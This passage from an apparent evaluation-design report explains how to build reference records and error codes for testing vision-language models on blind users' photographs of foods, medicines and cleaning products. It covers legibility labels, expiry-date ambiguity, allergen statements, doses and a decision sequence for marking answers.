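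At least half the products in each group should have a similar product in the test, such as pears and peaches from the same brand or two strengths of the same tablet. Otherwise a model can score well by recognising the brand and guessing its most popular variety. The foods without allergens help catch a model that warns about nuts whatever the package contains. The evaluator can print realistic pharmacy labels for invented patients, which avoids the privacy problem that led to prescriptions being removed from VizWiz.

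If three people photograph each of the 300 products, 30 participants would each handle 30 products and look for two things on each. Nearly half of Garg's respondents said that getting the information they wanted took two to four minutes, so at three minutes a search, each participant would work for three hours. Paying participants an assumed $30 an hour would cost $2,700, and buying the products at an assumed average of $6 would cost $1,800. Five quality votes on one photograph from each of the 1,800 searches would cost $1,188 at Chiu's rates. The total is about $5,700, excluding delivery and staff time.

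At least ten of the 30 participants should be over 65, an age group that Garg's survey barely reached, and some should have tremors or other conditions that make it hard to hold a phone steady. The group should also include people who have never regularly used these apps, since practice probably improves photographs.

An evaluator with less money can start with VizWiz, preferably its validation and test sets, and spend the money on new photographs of medicines and foods that contain allergens. The VizWiz photographs and the new ones need separate scores because they differ in age, packaging and how people took them. The evaluator should keep most of the new photographs unpublished, since developers may train their next models on any that are released.

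## Writing the reference record for each product

Each photograph now needs a reference record. Using the captions people have already written for VizWiz photographs would save months of work, but those captions vary in how much detail they give and in whether they identify the product correctly. Garg and colleagues started by treating them as the truth and had to stop because, when a model disagreed with a caption, they could not tell which was wrong.

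### Why existing captions cannot serve as the truth

Gurari, Zhao and colleagues (2020) collected the captions for *Captioning Images Taken by People Who Are Blind*, five for each of more than 39,000 photographs. According to *I Hope This Is Helpful* (Simons, Gurari and Fleischmann, 2020), workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk earned 55 cents for captioning five photographs, which took a median of just under four minutes, or about 47 seconds a photograph. The instructions asked them to describe everything that might matter to a blind person, in one sentence of at least eight words. "A red can of soup sitting on a kitchen counter" (an invented example) would pass, although it leaves out what the user needs to know.

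Many workers were unsure what to include. Simons and colleagues analysed 1,064 comments from 577 workers. In 104 of these comments, workers asked for examples of a good description. In 16, they asked what the photographs were for, or for other context that would help them choose the level of detail. A few workers wondered whether to include nutrition information or things outside the frame. In another 23 comments, workers complained about the limit on full stops, because an early version of the form counted decimal points as full stops, which would have made it awkward to enter a price or a dose of 2.5 mg.

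More careful workers would not have solved the problem, judging by *Why Does a Visual Question Have Different Answers?* (Bhattacharya, Li and Gurari, 2019). The researchers took 44,955 questions about pictures, about two-thirds of them from VizWiz, for which ten people had not all given the same answer. Five workers reviewed each question and its answers and ticked possible reasons for the differences. Counting a reason when at least two workers chose it, the researchers found ambiguity in 81.3% of the questions, different levels of detail and synonyms in about 70% each, and careless or junk answers in only 1.1%. Poor image quality was a reason for 23.8% of the VizWiz questions, compared with 2.6% of those in a comparison set of ordinary web pictures.

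Two people may honestly describe the same can differently, one as "soup" and the other as "low-sodium chicken noodle soup." A form with a separate field for each fact shows them how much detail to give, and a list of accepted names covers synonyms. Simons and colleagues also suggest replacing the blank text box with a checklist or template.

### Product, brand and variety

Garg and colleagues used a form with three fields. "Product" is the general term, such as soup or medication. "Brand" is any brand information they could detect, and "variety" is the type or flavour, such as peanut or low sodium. They filled in the fields by these rules:

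- Use the most specific product name, so "granola" instead of "cereal".
- Include the sub-brand, the name of a range within a brand, as well as the brand.
- Add known flavours and ingredients, and anything that affects diets or allergies, such as "zero sugar" or "peanut butter".

One researcher filled in the record, searching online for pictures of the product if necessary. A second researcher then checked every photograph and its record. They discussed any disagreement and dropped the photograph if they could not settle it.

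Despite months of careful work, the published examples are still inconsistent. The record for a box of Corn Pops lists the manufacturer, Kellogg's, as the brand and "Corn Pops" as the variety. The record for Honey Nut Cheerios lists "Cheerios" as the brand and omits the manufacturer, General Mills. A caption therefore has to name the manufacturer of the Corn Pops but not of the Cheerios. Molmo wrongly described one of the Cheerios boxes as a Kellogg's product, and the researchers marked the caption correct.

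An evaluator can prevent this by dividing the facts into required and optional ones. A caption must include every required fact and may leave out optional ones, but any optional fact it includes must be true. If the record lists General Mills as an optional fact, the caption "Honey Nut Cheerios" would pass and "Kellogg's Honey Nut Cheerios" would fail.

Sub-brands cause a different inconsistency. Garg's team put "PODS" under variety for a packet of Tide detergent, but put "Produce Partners" under brand for a McCormick seasoning mix. This doesn't affect a verdict on the whole caption, which must include every word regardless of its field in the record. But it would distort separate scores for brand and variety, because the same mistake would count as a brand error for one product and a variety error for another.

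### Two questions that one record can confuse

A record that only identifies the product does not show how much of the identifying information is visible in the photograph. Garg's examples include a badly framed picture of a 12-pack of Sprite Zero, which GPT-4.1 called Dr Pepper and the other three models called Pepsi. The record gives the brand as Sprite but does not say how much of the name is in view, so readers cannot tell whether the models misread the name or made one up.

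A cautious caption can be marked incorrect when the researchers inferred the product from partial evidence. In its caption for a can of Manwich, a sauce for sloppy joes, GPT-4.1 described the brand and variety as "not fully visible". The photograph showed only part of the "M" in the logo. The researchers marked the caption incorrect because it lacked the brand and the product type. They had identified the can from the "M" and a picture of the prepared dish, which is easy for an American who knows the brand but much harder for anyone else.

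Their prompt made the problem worse by telling all four models not to mention blur or say that an object was only partly visible. A model that followed this instruction could not explain why the user needed to take another picture. Evaluators testing whether models recognise a bad photograph should leave it out of the prompt.

If the flavour is printed outside the frame, a model cannot honestly name it. The model should give the facts that are in view and ask for another photograph. To mark that answer correct, the evaluator needs a legibility label for every field, because one photograph can show the brand clearly and cut off the flavour.

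*RxScribe Bench* (Somil, Saini and colleagues, 2026) tests models on handwritten prescriptions from Indian clinics. Annotators marked each field as clear, partial, blurred or not visible. A model that fills in a field marked not visible has fabricated the value, while one that leaves a partial or blurred field blank has missed information that a human annotator could recover.

Somil and colleagues score partial and blurred fields in the same way, so three labels are enough for packages:

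| Label | When to use it |
|---|---|
| Clearly | An annotator can read the print without effort |
| Partly | The print is blurred, cut off or covered, but an annotator can still work out the value |
| Not at all | The print is outside the frame, on another side of the package, or too spoiled to read |

The annotator should record the reason for any rating of "partly" or "not at all", because the user needs different advice depending on the reason. Turning a can will bring hidden print into view, but it will not fix a blurred photo. A logo or mascot that belongs to only one brand can count as "partly", but a colour cannot, since many brands use blue boxes, for example.

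Two people who have not seen the package or the rest of the record should label legibility, because people who already know the answer are bad judges of it. They write down what they can read in the photograph, and the evaluator compares their notes with the verified values. If the two people disagree and a third cannot settle it, the evaluator can leave that field out of the score for that photograph and keep the others. Somil and colleagues similarly exempt medicines from ingredient scoring, instead of giving them a zero, when they cannot reduce them to a definite list of ingredients.

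These labels record what people can read, so a model that reads blurred print better than the annotators would look as if it were guessing. The pairs of similar products in the sampling plan help to distinguish better reading from guessing, because a model that guesses is unlikely to identify both products in a pair correctly.

### A naming standard from the shops

Manufacturers and retailers already have a standard for naming products from GS1, the organisation that runs the barcode numbering system. GS1 Australia's *Trade Item Description* builds a name from the brand, sub-brand, functional name, variant and net content, in that order. The functional name is what Garg's team call the product, and the variant is the variety. Its invented example is "GS1 Classic Chocolate Dark 200g", with "x 100" added at the end for a case of 100 bars. GS1 New Zealand's *Healthcare industry* guide applies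 the same formula to healthcare products.

The formula improves on three fields by giving the sub-brand its own field, where both "PODS" and "Produce Partners" would go, and by keeping the quantity out of the variety. GS1 Belgium & Luxembourg's *Product description* also tells suppliers to fill in the variant when there are several products of the same brand and format, as with the woman who had two cans of fruit.

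The finished descriptions are less useful than the fields because suppliers write them for databases, where nobody has to understand them by ear. GS1 Australia advises against abbreviations, but an example in GS1 Germany's *tradeItemDescription [3517]* contains "Deodorant AP Stick", where AP presumably means antiperspirant. Suppliers also regularly enter brand names and descriptions incorrectly and inconsistently, according to GS1 Belgium & Luxembourg's *Filling the brand and description of a product*. This concerns do-it-yourself, garden and pet products, and food data may be better, but an evaluator should still check every value against the package. The catalogue may not help at all with VizWiz photographs, because the products may have changed or disappeared since the early 2010s.

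An evaluator should therefore use the five GS1 fields and fill them in from the package. The manufacturer can be a sixth, optional field. GS1's naming formula does not cover photographs, so the evaluator has to add the legibility labels separately.

### Rules for recurring hard cases

**Sub-brand or variety.** A sub-brand is a name that covers several varieties. For example, "Produce Partners" is a sub-brand because it covers more than one seasoning mix, and "Great Guacamole" is one of its varieties. The sub-brand is a required fact only if the user could pick up the wrong product without it. It is required for Tide Pods because Tide also sells liquid detergent, which people use differently.

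**Synonyms.** Garg's team accepted "soft drink" for "soda" and "crisps" for "chips", but mostly kept such decisions in their general marking rules, which can leave doubt about particular products. For example, Molmo called a box of Quaker instant oatmeal "oatmeal packets" and got the flavour right, but the researchers marked the caption incorrect because it didn't say "instant oatmeal". Some annotators would probably have accepted it.

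It is better to list accepted names in the record itself, as Somil and colleagues do for the active ingredients of medicines. They allow another name, spelling or abbreviation for the same substance, but not a separately marketed product of the same class. Paracetamol and acetaminophen are the same drug, so each is an accepted name for the other. Ibuprofen is also a painkiller but a different drug, so it is not an accepted name for paracetamol. With the list in the record, anyone who marks the answers again later can apply the same decisions.

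The record should also list wrong names that are close to the right one, such as "Diet Coke" for Coke Zero. Annotators will come across reasonable synonyms that nobody listed. When they do, the evaluator should add the synonym and mark every answer about that product again, or the verdict will depend on which model's answer was marked first.

The record for a multipack must give the number of items and the size of each, both under net content. Garg's team treated "12-pack" as a serious error when the photograph showed a single 12-ounce can. The two are easy to confuse when the variety field holds sizes as well as flavours. The record should describe the object in the photograph, so a can taken out of a 12-pack is recorded as one can. If a box holds several flavours, the record should list them all. A GS1 guideline (2026) gives examples for awkward packages, including a shampoo two-pack and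 a package of shampoo and conditioner.

**Store brands.** The brand is the name printed on the package, such as Great Value on a can of Walmart's kidney beans. The retailer's name can be an optional fact. A national brand of nearly the same product is never an accepted synonym, because the ingredients may differ. For example, Molmo read the word "organics" on a carton of O Organics almond milk and wrongly suggested the brand Horizon Organic.

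Some packaging has the same information in more than one language. The Tide packet, for example, has the word for detergent in three. The record holds the value in the language of the answers and lists the other printed versions as accepted names. Someone who speaks the languages should check that the versions match. If the photograph cuts off the English flavour but shows the French one, the flavour is still legible, because a model can translate it. The field therefore takes the better of the two legibility labels.

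### A complete record for a can of soup

Suppose the evaluator has bought a can of Hillside Farmhouse low-sodium chicken noodle soup, and a participant has photographed it twice. Photograph A shows the front of the can, slightly blurred. The participant turned the can for photograph B, so most of the front label is out of view.

| Field | Value on the can | Accepted names | Photograph A | Photograph B |
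|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Soup | Canned soup | Clearly | Clearly, in the cooking instructions |
| Brand | Hillside | None | Clearly | Partly: the last two letters are cut off |
| Sub-brand (optional) | Farmhouse | None | Clearly | Not at all: outside the frame |
| Variety: flavour | Chicken noodle | Chicken and noodles | Partly: blurred | Not at all: outside the frame |
| Variety: dietary version | Low sodium | Low salt | Not at all: on the side of the can | Clearly |
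| Net content (optional) | One can, 10.5 oz (298 g) | None | Partly: blurred | Not at all: outside the frame |
| Manufacturer (optional) | Hillside Foods | None | Not at all: on the back | Clearly |

Variety has two rows because a model can get the flavour right and miss the dietary version. The sub-brand is optional, assuming Hillside sells only one low-sodium chicken noodle soup. The record should also list "reduced sodium" and "no salt added" as wrong answers. Under US labelling rules, "low sodium" means at most 140 mg in a standard serving, but "reduced sodium" means only that the product has at least 25% less than the usual version. A reduced-sodium soup can still be very salty, which matters to somebody on a restricted diet. The expiry date, ingredients and allergens need further rows with their own rules.

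The first three columns describe the can, and the evaluator fills them in once, with the can in hand. Only the last two depend on the photographs, so the easiest approach is to keep one sheet for each product and a separate, shorter one for each photograph. The sampling plan would then require 300 product sheets and at least 1,800 photograph sheets. Each product sheet should also include the barcode number, the purchase date and the names of the person who wrote it and the person who checked it.

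The two photographs need different answers. For photograph B, a good answer is "Hillside low-sodium soup. I can't see the flavour, so please turn the can." Every soup has a flavour, so the model can infer that the flavour is out of view. "Hillside low-sodium tomato soup" would be a wrong value, and "Hillside low-sodium chicken noodle soup" would be a lucky guess. If the record had no legibility labels, a scorer would mark the guess as perfect and the request to turn the can as a failure.

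For photograph A, "Hillside chicken noodle soup" is as much as a model can reasonably give. Nothing on the front suggests that the can is a low-sodium version, and a sighted person looking at the same picture would not ask. The model should not lose marks for this, although a user who has to avoid salt still lacks a fact she needs. Beside each required field marked "not at all", the photograph sheet should therefore also record whether a careful reader could tell that something was missing. The entry is "yes" for the flavour in photograph B and "no" for the sodium in photograph A.

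## Recording expiry dates, ingredients, allergens, doses and warnings

The record for the can of soup still has no rows for its expiry date, ingredients or allergens. Garg and colleagues could not reliably code dates and ingredients. An evaluator holding the package can copy the printed text, but must still decide which answers to count as correct when a date can be read two ways or the photo doesn't show a tablet's strength.

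### Why photographs often miss the small print

A legible photograph may still not show the information the user wants. Davis, Xie and Gurari (2020), in *Quality of images showing medication packaging from individuals with vision impairments*, judged 46% of 265 VizWiz photographs of medicine packages legible, but found that only 5% held enough information to answer the user's question definitively. The 5% figure probably understates how useful the photographs were, because 134 of them had no question attached. But the researchers also listed "incomplete display of key information" as a major problem, which sharper focus would not fix.

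Manufacturers commonly print ingredient lists in 6- to 8-point type. *HalalBench* (Arief, 2026) reports that letters of that size are only 10 to 20 pixels high in a phone photograph, while many text-recognition programs are designed for letters 32 pixels high. Arief, who develops a halal-checking app, tested four such programs on 36 package images. The best found about 26% of the printed ingredients, and all four recognised less than 10% of the text in lists smaller than 7 points. These scores are a poor guide to how a current vision-language model would perform, because the programs were conventional text readers and also lost marks for grouping words into the wrong ingredients. The pixel counts still matter, because the camera limits how much detail any model receives. Pharmacy labels have a similar problem. Leat, Krishnamoorthy and colleagues report in *Improving the legibility of prescription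 medication labels* that most fail print guidelines, especially on size.

Older reading aids read curved surfaces poorly. Granquist, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation and Comparison of Artificial Intelligence Vision Aids*, tested Seeing AI and the OrCam MyEye 1, a portable reader. Both recognised more than 95% of the text in flat, plain documents, but only 13% to 57% of formatted text on curved surfaces. The 13% that Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues cite for surfaces such as pill bottles is the bottom of that range.

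Vision-language models handle curved labels better, at least when they only have to name the product. On Garg and colleagues' low-quality photographs, GPT-4.1 identified 77.1% of products with a rounded label but no large panel of text, and 73.9% of those with neither. However, some distortion that leaves a brand name in large letters legible may make the dose on a pill bottle unreadable. One survey respondent complained that a tool would not read all the instructions on rounded bottles such as eye drops.

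*Human-AI Collaboration for Remote Sighted Assistance* describes these surfaces as extremely challenging for sighted helpers, also, to read through a camera feed, because the text looks distorted and the surface reflects light. This is another reason to fill in the record from the package itself.

Partly legible numbers are harder to complete than partly legible words. Someone who sees "Tid" on a packet of detergent can supply the "e", but a strength that begins with 1 may be 1 mg, 10 mg or 100 mg. *A Very High-Speed Validation Scheme Based on Template Matching* describes a factory system for checking the dates on drink cans, where each character's meaning depends on its position. The system calculates which date should be on the can and compares the print with it, but a phone app can't make this check because it has no expected date.

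A date also has several parts, and an error in any one makes the whole date wrong. *Evaluation of new approaches to the access of official monitoring results* reports a 2019 test of software that read the labels on live shellfish. The software got the species right on 88% of labels. It read 69% of the separate days and months correctly but only 50% of whole dates, close to the 48% expected if day and month errors were independent (0.69 × 0.69).

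When the print is on another side of the package, a model may describe what such products usually contain. In *Probing the Gaps in ChatGPT Live Video Chat for Real-World Assistance* (2025), blind participants showed objects to ChatGPT over live video. One held up two seasoning bottles with the ingredients out of view and asked what was in them. ChatGPT described what oregano and chili-lime seasoning typically contain, and gave much the same answer when the participant asked for the ingredients "on the bottles". Another participant asked about the calories in a carton of juice, and ChatGPT answered that it typically had around 150 to 170 per serving. That was too high, since the cartons in that task had 35 or 100.

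### What recent tests measured

Current models read large, clear numbers well. *Seeing Like a Shopper* (November 2026) tested whether models including Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna could find the product with a given price in pictures of shop shelves, and they succeeded on 69 or 70 of the 70 shelves. This result doesn't show how well they would read a date stamped on the base of a can and photographed by someone who cannot see it.

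Vision-language models still have difficulty reading medicine information. In September 2026, Somil and colleagues published a test of four models on 200 prescriptions, and all four scored 20 to 29 percentage points lower on the table of medicines than on the rest of the sheet. The gap may be smaller on printed packages, which should be easier to read than handwriting. Sai Sachin and Karthikeyan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence for medication recognition and safety*, reviewed 91 studies and found that few tested a system on outside data, on medicines missing from its training, or in clinical use. A high published score for recognising medicines is therefore weak evidence that a system will correctly identify an unfamiliar medicine in a blind person's home.

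Fewer tests cover expiry dates. *Naviblind* (Tran, Truong and colleagues, 2025) includes the date among the facts that visually impaired people need, and contains 1,125 questions in Vietnamese about pictures of products. Only 75 of the pictures are original photographs, and the other 150 are copies that the researchers flipped horizontally and rotated by 30 degrees. Flipping reverses the print, which seldom happens in blind users' photographs, so two-thirds of the pictures are unrealistic. Evaluators can rotate photographs of labels but should not flip them.

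Some users ask whether food is safe instead of asking for its expiry date. In *Visual Language Model-based Food Safety Support*, Hansen, Setia and colleagues (2025) asked four models this question about 120 pictures of fresh or rotten food. The reported percentages imply that 60 of the pictures showed rotten food.

| Model | Rotten food called safe, out of 60 | No definite answer, out of 120 |
|---|---|---|
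| ChatGPT-4 Vision | 1 (1.7%) | 17 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 12 (20.0%) | 4 |
| VisPercep | 13 (21.7%) | 0 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 16 (26.7%) | 44 |

VisPercep had the highest overall accuracy (87.5%) but called rotten food safe 13 times as often as ChatGPT did. In a second test, on 352 time-lapse pictures of food spoiling, ChatGPT gave the fewest false "safe" answers (14) and LLaVA gave the most (127). Newer models have replaced all four, so these rates are out of date.

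The test also covered only spoilage that a camera can see. Chicken can look fresh after its use-by date, and bread can go mouldy before its best-before date. The reference record should therefore list the printed date and the food's visible condition separately, and leave out any judgement that the food is "safe".

### Copy the print before interpreting it

Annotators should copy the text on the package exactly before interpreting it. *Reading, Not Thinking* (2026) instructs models to transcribe all visible text exactly, write "illegible" in place of anything unclear, and not interpret, summarise or translate. The same instruction works for people. If an annotator records only "3 April 2027", nobody can later check whether the date on the can was printed as "03/04/27" or "3 APR 27".

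It is reasonable to forgive spelling mistakes in words, but doses, dates and quantities need an exact match. Arief's more lenient score accepts an ingredient if it differs from the printed name by no more than two characters, so "gelaton" counts as "gelatin". The same tolerance would accept "200 mg" when the printed dose is "100 mg".

A number also needs its unit and its basis, meaning the amount of product it refers to. A soup with 300 mg of sodium per 100 g has 900 mg in a 300 g serving, so "300 mg of sodium" is incomplete. *A Conservative OCR-Enabled Workflow for R214 Sodium Screening* (2026) proposes checking the basis before comparing the sodium in South African foods with legal limits.

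If the photograph cuts off or blurs any digit, the annotator should normally label the number "not at all" rather than "partly", because a person can rarely work out the missing digit. The exception is a number that appears twice, for example on the front of the package and again in the directions.

The record also has to show whether missing print is absent only from the photograph or from the package itself. A model should ask for another picture in the first case, but no picture will help in the second. Only someone who has examined every side of the package can enter "not printed". For print missing from a VizWiz photograph, the entry has to be "unknown" because the package can't be examined.

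Labelling law affects what the annotator should expect to find on a package. In 2025, EU law required "use by" dates on foods that spoil quickly and could become dangerous, and "best before" dates on most other packaged foods. US federal law required a date only on infant formula, so a can sold in the US without a date was not necessarily faulty or damaged. These rules change, so the evaluator should look up the current ones for each country where the products were sold.

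### Expiry dates

Suppose the base of a can of Hillside soup has two lines of print, "BB 03/04/27" and "L5093 14:22". The evaluator's entry might look like this:

| Row | Entry |
|---|---|
| Printed date | 03/04/27 |
| Kind of date | Best before, from "BB" |
| Possible readings | 3 April 2027 or 4 March 2027 |
| Verified date | 3 April 2027 |
| Evidence | Another can of the same soup has the date 25/04/27 |
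| Other codes | L5093 (lot code), 14:22 (time of packing) |

The two readings are 30 days apart. This kind of ambiguity affects every date whose day is 12 or lower and differs from the month, which is 132 dates a year (12 × 11), or 36% of the total.

The date on the second can settles the order because 25 can't be a month. The country of sale also helps, because EU rules in 2025 put the day before the month, while Americans usually write the month first. The lot code, which identifies the batch, supports the same reading if this manufacturer uses the last digit of the year followed by the day of the year. Day 93 of 2025 was 3 April, exactly two years before the best-before date. But manufacturers design their own lot codes, so a code alone shouldn't settle the order.

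A model that receives only a photograph of the base doesn't have the evidence from the second can, so the best answer is "Best before 03/04/27, which could mean 3 April or 4 March". Answering only "3 April 2027" would be a guess, even though it happens to be correct. If "DD/MM/YY" appears beside the date, the model should give one date. The photograph sheet therefore needs a separate legibility label for the order of day and month.

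Some dates leave out the day. "04/27" on a medicine normally means April 2027, so any day a model adds is made up. "APR 27" could mean either April 2027 or 27 April, so the annotator should enter both readings until another package shows which is correct.

The kind of date is a separate required fact. "Best before" concerns quality and "use by" concerns safety, so an answer that swaps them is wrong even if it gets every digit right. "Packed on" and "sell by" dates also need their own rows. Recording these dates and the lot code lets markers see whether a model misread the expiry date or read the wrong line.

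### Ingredients and allergens

An ingredient list is too long to score as a single fact. The 50 real photographs in Arief's collection average about 17 marked ingredients each. If errors were independent, a model that read each ingredient correctly 95% of the time would get all 17 right only 42% of the time (0.95^17). Marking the whole list right or wrong would also treat misspelling "maltodextrin" the same as missing "peanuts".

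The annotator should copy the whole ingredient list once, then give a separate row to each ingredient that the test will ask about. Each row should include all accepted names, because a substance can appear as a word or a code. For example, carmine, a red colouring that many Muslims and vegetarians avoid, may appear only as E120. Lists in several languages also need care. Arief found that text readers merged words from neighbouring translations, which accounted for 22% of the errors.

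Each allergen needs one of four entries. The examples come from an imaginary granola bar.

| What the package says | Entry in the record | A wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| "Contains almonds" | Almonds: contains | "It may contain nuts" |
| "May contain peanuts" | Peanuts: may contain | "It has no peanuts" |
| "Free from milk" | Milk: free from | "It contains milk" |
| Nothing about sesame on any side | Sesame: no statement | "It is sesame-free" |

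A model can easily misread "free from milk" in blurred print, because it may pick out "milk" and miss "free from". A product may also carry two statements about the same allergen. A bar may have "dairy-free" on the front, because the recipe contains no milk, and "may contain milk" on the back, because the factory also handles milk. The record should include both statements, since an answer based on the front alone is incomplete.

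An allergen recorded as "no statement" may still be present. In 2025, "may contain" warnings were voluntary in both the EU and the US, so a manufacturer could leave one out even if traces were possible. Manufacturers had to declare 14 allergens in the EU, including celery and mustard, and nine in the US. The US added sesame to its list only in 2023, so American products in VizWiz photographs from the early 2010s may contain sesame that their labels don't list.

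The annotator must read the ingredients even if the package has a separate "Contains" line. US rules let manufacturers declare allergens in either place. EU rules require them to emphasise allergens in the ingredient list, often in bold type, so a European package may have no "Contains" line. If a photograph cuts off the last few ingredients, the allergens in the rest can still be "clearly" legible, but an answer from the model that any other allergen is absent would be unfounded.

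### Medicines

One VizWiz user photographed a medicine and asked what it was. In *VizWiz VQA*, a published copy of the questions and crowd answers, some sighted respondents answered "unanswerable" and others "night time" or "night time cold medicine". "Night time" distinguishes one version of a remedy from another but does not identify the drugs in it. Someone who has already taken paracetamol needs to know whether the cold remedy also contains it.

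The record for a medicine therefore needs rows for:

- **Active ingredients:** every one of them, since cold remedies often combine several.
- **Strength:** the amount of each active ingredient, with its unit and basis, such as "120 mg in 5 ml" for a syrup.
- **Form:** tablet, capsule, syrup, cream or drops, and any special type such as "slow release".
- **Directions:** how much to take, how often, and the daily maximum, in the words on the label.

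A second annotator should check the units and decimal points in each dose. Confusing milligrams with micrograms changes the dose by a factor of 1,000, and missing a blurred decimal point turns 2.5 mg into 25 mg.

The active ingredient counts as "clearly" legible only if its name is visible in the photograph. A brand name isn't enough, because identifying the ingredient from it requires knowing what the brand contains. Somil and colleagues traced most of the models' fabrications in their most dangerous category to gaps in drug knowledge rather than misreading.

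If a pharmacy has put its own label on the box, the directions on that label are the required ones because they are for this patient. The manufacturer's general directions go in a separate row. Otherwise, an annotator could mark "one tablet three times a day" as correct because it is printed on the box, even though the pharmacy label reads "one at night".

Suppose a participant photographs a box of ibuprofen tablets and cuts off its right-hand edge, where the strength is.

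| Field | Value on the box | Label for this photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Active ingredient | Ibuprofen | Clearly |
| Strength | 400 mg in each tablet | Not at all: outside the frame |
| Form | Tablets | Clearly |
| Number of tablets (optional) | 24 | Clearly |
| Directions | One tablet, up to three times a day | Not at all: on the back |

Every tablet has a strength, so a careful reader could tell that it is missing from the photo. A good answer would be "Ibuprofen tablets, pack of 24. I can't see the strength, so please move the camera to the right." The answer "ibuprofen 200 mg" would include an invented strength, which is plausible because 200 mg is common. If the tablets were actually 400 mg, somebody who believed that answer and took two to get 400 mg would take 800 mg.

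If a photograph cuts off the edge of the box that shows the strength, a model that answers "Ibuprofen 400 mg" can be right only by luck. Evaluators can detect such guesses with the pairs of similar products in the sampling plan. If a second photograph shows a 200 mg box with the same edge cut off, a model that gives a strength for both boxes is guessing, even if one answer is right.

### Cleaning products

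For a cleaning product, the annotator should copy the hazard word exactly and record the statements that explain the hazard, any instruction about mixing, and what to do after contact with skin or eyes. In 2025, EU labels used "Danger" for more severe hazards and "Warning" for less severe ones, while American household products could also have "Caution". An answer that changes "Danger" to "Warning" understates the hazard, even though the words are close in ordinary speech.

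Some labels show hazards as symbols, such as a liquid eating into a hand and a surface. The record should give the symbol's meaning ("corrosive"), and a plain description of the hazard, such as "burns skin", should also count as correct. An answer that describes only a red diamond with a drawing inside doesn't tell the user what the hazard is.

Warnings against mixing products vary in scope, and the record should preserve that scope. "Do not mix with acids" covers many limescale removers, while "do not use together with other products" rules out mixing with anything else. "Use with care" is not an acceptable substitute for either, because it does not tell the user to avoid mixing, and bleach mixed with an acid releases chlorine gas.

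These warnings are often on the back of the bottle, so a photograph of the front may show none. If a model relies on such a photograph to tell the user that the product is safe to mix, it has invented a detail, just as it would by calling the granola bar sesame-free.

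## Sorting answers into kinds of error

A score that counts only correct answers can miss a large change in the number of wrong answers users hear. Jayaraman (2026), in *Where Does an On-Device Prescription Reader Lose Medications?*, tested a phone program on 49 photographs of 15 invented prescriptions. The program's language model often named medicines that were not on the sheet. A filter that deleted names unsupported by the text cut these false names from 45 to 1 and removed no correct ones. The program found only 8% of the medicines with or without the filter, so counting only correct medicines would have shown no improvement.

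### The kinds, with an example of each

| Kind | What the answer does | What the photograph shows | The answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | Leaves out a needed fact that is legible | Children's sunscreen, factor 50 | "A bottle of children's sunscreen" |
| Too general | Gives a true but broader term | Ground cumin | "A jar of spice" |
| Wrong value | States a legible fact incorrectly | Toothpaste for sensitive teeth | "Whitening toothpaste" |
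| Invented detail | States something for which the photograph gives no evidence | The front of a shampoo bottle, with no mention of age | "Shampoo, suitable for babies" |
| Abstention | Admits that the model cannot tell | Eye drops, with the name in view | "Eye drops, but I can't read the name" |
| Question ignored | Does not address the question | A milk carton, after the user asks for the date | "A white carton with a blue cap" |

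An answer that is too general, such as "a can of Hillside fruit", counts as an omission in the totals. It should also be marked separately because the listener knows what to ask next.

These kinds of error describe what an answer states, without explaining why the model produced it. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) includes a category for plausible answers that reflect what is common instead of what the picture shows. But an annotator who sees the answer "peaches" for a can of pears can't tell whether the model guessed or misread the label.

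The causes of errors are easier to investigate after the answers have been marked. In *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI* (2026), researchers asked models about objects missing from their descriptions to separate objects the models had failed to detect from those they had misnamed and those they could name but had left out. An evaluator can do the same with the jar of cumin by asking "Which spice?" A correct reply suggests that a better prompt might fix the caption, but it shouldn't change the caption's mark.

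*VIABLE* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides failures in AI answers to blind people into 12 types, but a longer list is not necessarily more precise. One type covers both misread text and overlooked details, and another covers visible information that the answer fails to report, so a caption that leaves out "pears" fits either. The scheme does include one useful type that the table lacks, for answers that contradict themselves. If a caption calls the same fruit pears and then peaches, the annotator should record a wrong value, since the listener can't know which to believe.

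### A decision sequence

The annotator should check each field in the record against the answer, because reading the answer alone won't show which facts are missing. Zhao and colleagues tested automatic judges and found that omissions were among the hardest failures for them to diagnose.

If the user asked a question, the annotator first checks whether the answer addresses it. If not, the mark is "question ignored" and the annotator can stop there. Otherwise, each field goes through five steps:

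1. Is the field required? If it is optional and the answer doesn't state it, go to the next field. Otherwise, continue.
2. Is it legible in this photograph? If its label is "not at all", any value in the answer is an invented detail, while silence or "I can't see it" is not an error. Go to the next field.
3. Did the answer state it? For a required field, silence is an omission, "I can't tell" is an abstention, and a broader term is too general. If the answer gives a specific value, continue.
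4. Is the statement right? If it matches the verified value or an accepted name, mark it right.
5. If it doesn't match, does the difference change which product it is? If so, mark a wrong value. If not, as with a misspelled flavour, mark it right and add the wording to the accepted names. For doses, dates and quantities, every difference counts.

The annotator then rereads the whole answer for claims that belong to no field, such as "gluten-free". Any such claim is an invented detail if the photograph gives no evidence for it.

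Some values fit two kinds of error. One photograph of the Hillside soup cut off the flavour, so the answer "tomato" is an invented detail. It is also a wrong value, because the can holds chicken noodle. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* classifies such answers by the fault that, if corrected alone, would make the answer right. Changing "tomato" to "chicken noodle" would still leave a guess, whereas removing the flavour from the answer would leave nothing wrong. The answer should therefore be marked "invented detail", with a note of whether the invented value happens to be true.

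This rule works for a single field but often fails for a whole caption. If both the brand and the flavour are wrong, correcting only one still leaves the caption wrong.

### Two published codebooks

Garg and colleagues marked each caption correct or incorrect. They allowed minor spelling mistakes and synonyms but were strict about brands, sub-brands and the ingredients that distinguish one food from another. They also marked a caption incorrect if it contained a major made-up detail or an error that changed its meaning. Their examples are a 12-ounce can reported as a 12-pack and fried chicken reported as grilled.

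They did not define "major", and their published captions show how much that leaves to judgement. Two captions of the same photograph of Mucinex, a cough medicine, passed although one gave 14 tablets and the other 10. Two captions of one Honey Nut Cheerios box passed with net weights of 595 g and 481 g. At least one caption in each pair must be wrong, but the annotators had nothing to check these quantities against because the reference records had no field for them.

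The single verdict also groups very different failures together. Gemini's caption for a tub of Lite n' Easy meatballs got the brand wrong but gave the product as "Deli Napoli Meatballs" and included the storage temperature. Molmo's caption called the same tub Philadelphia cream cheese. Both were marked "incorrect". The published examples list what each failed caption lacked, but they use the single heading "Missing" for both the Sprite that models called Pepsi and the Manwich can whose brand GPT-4.1 described as not fully visible.

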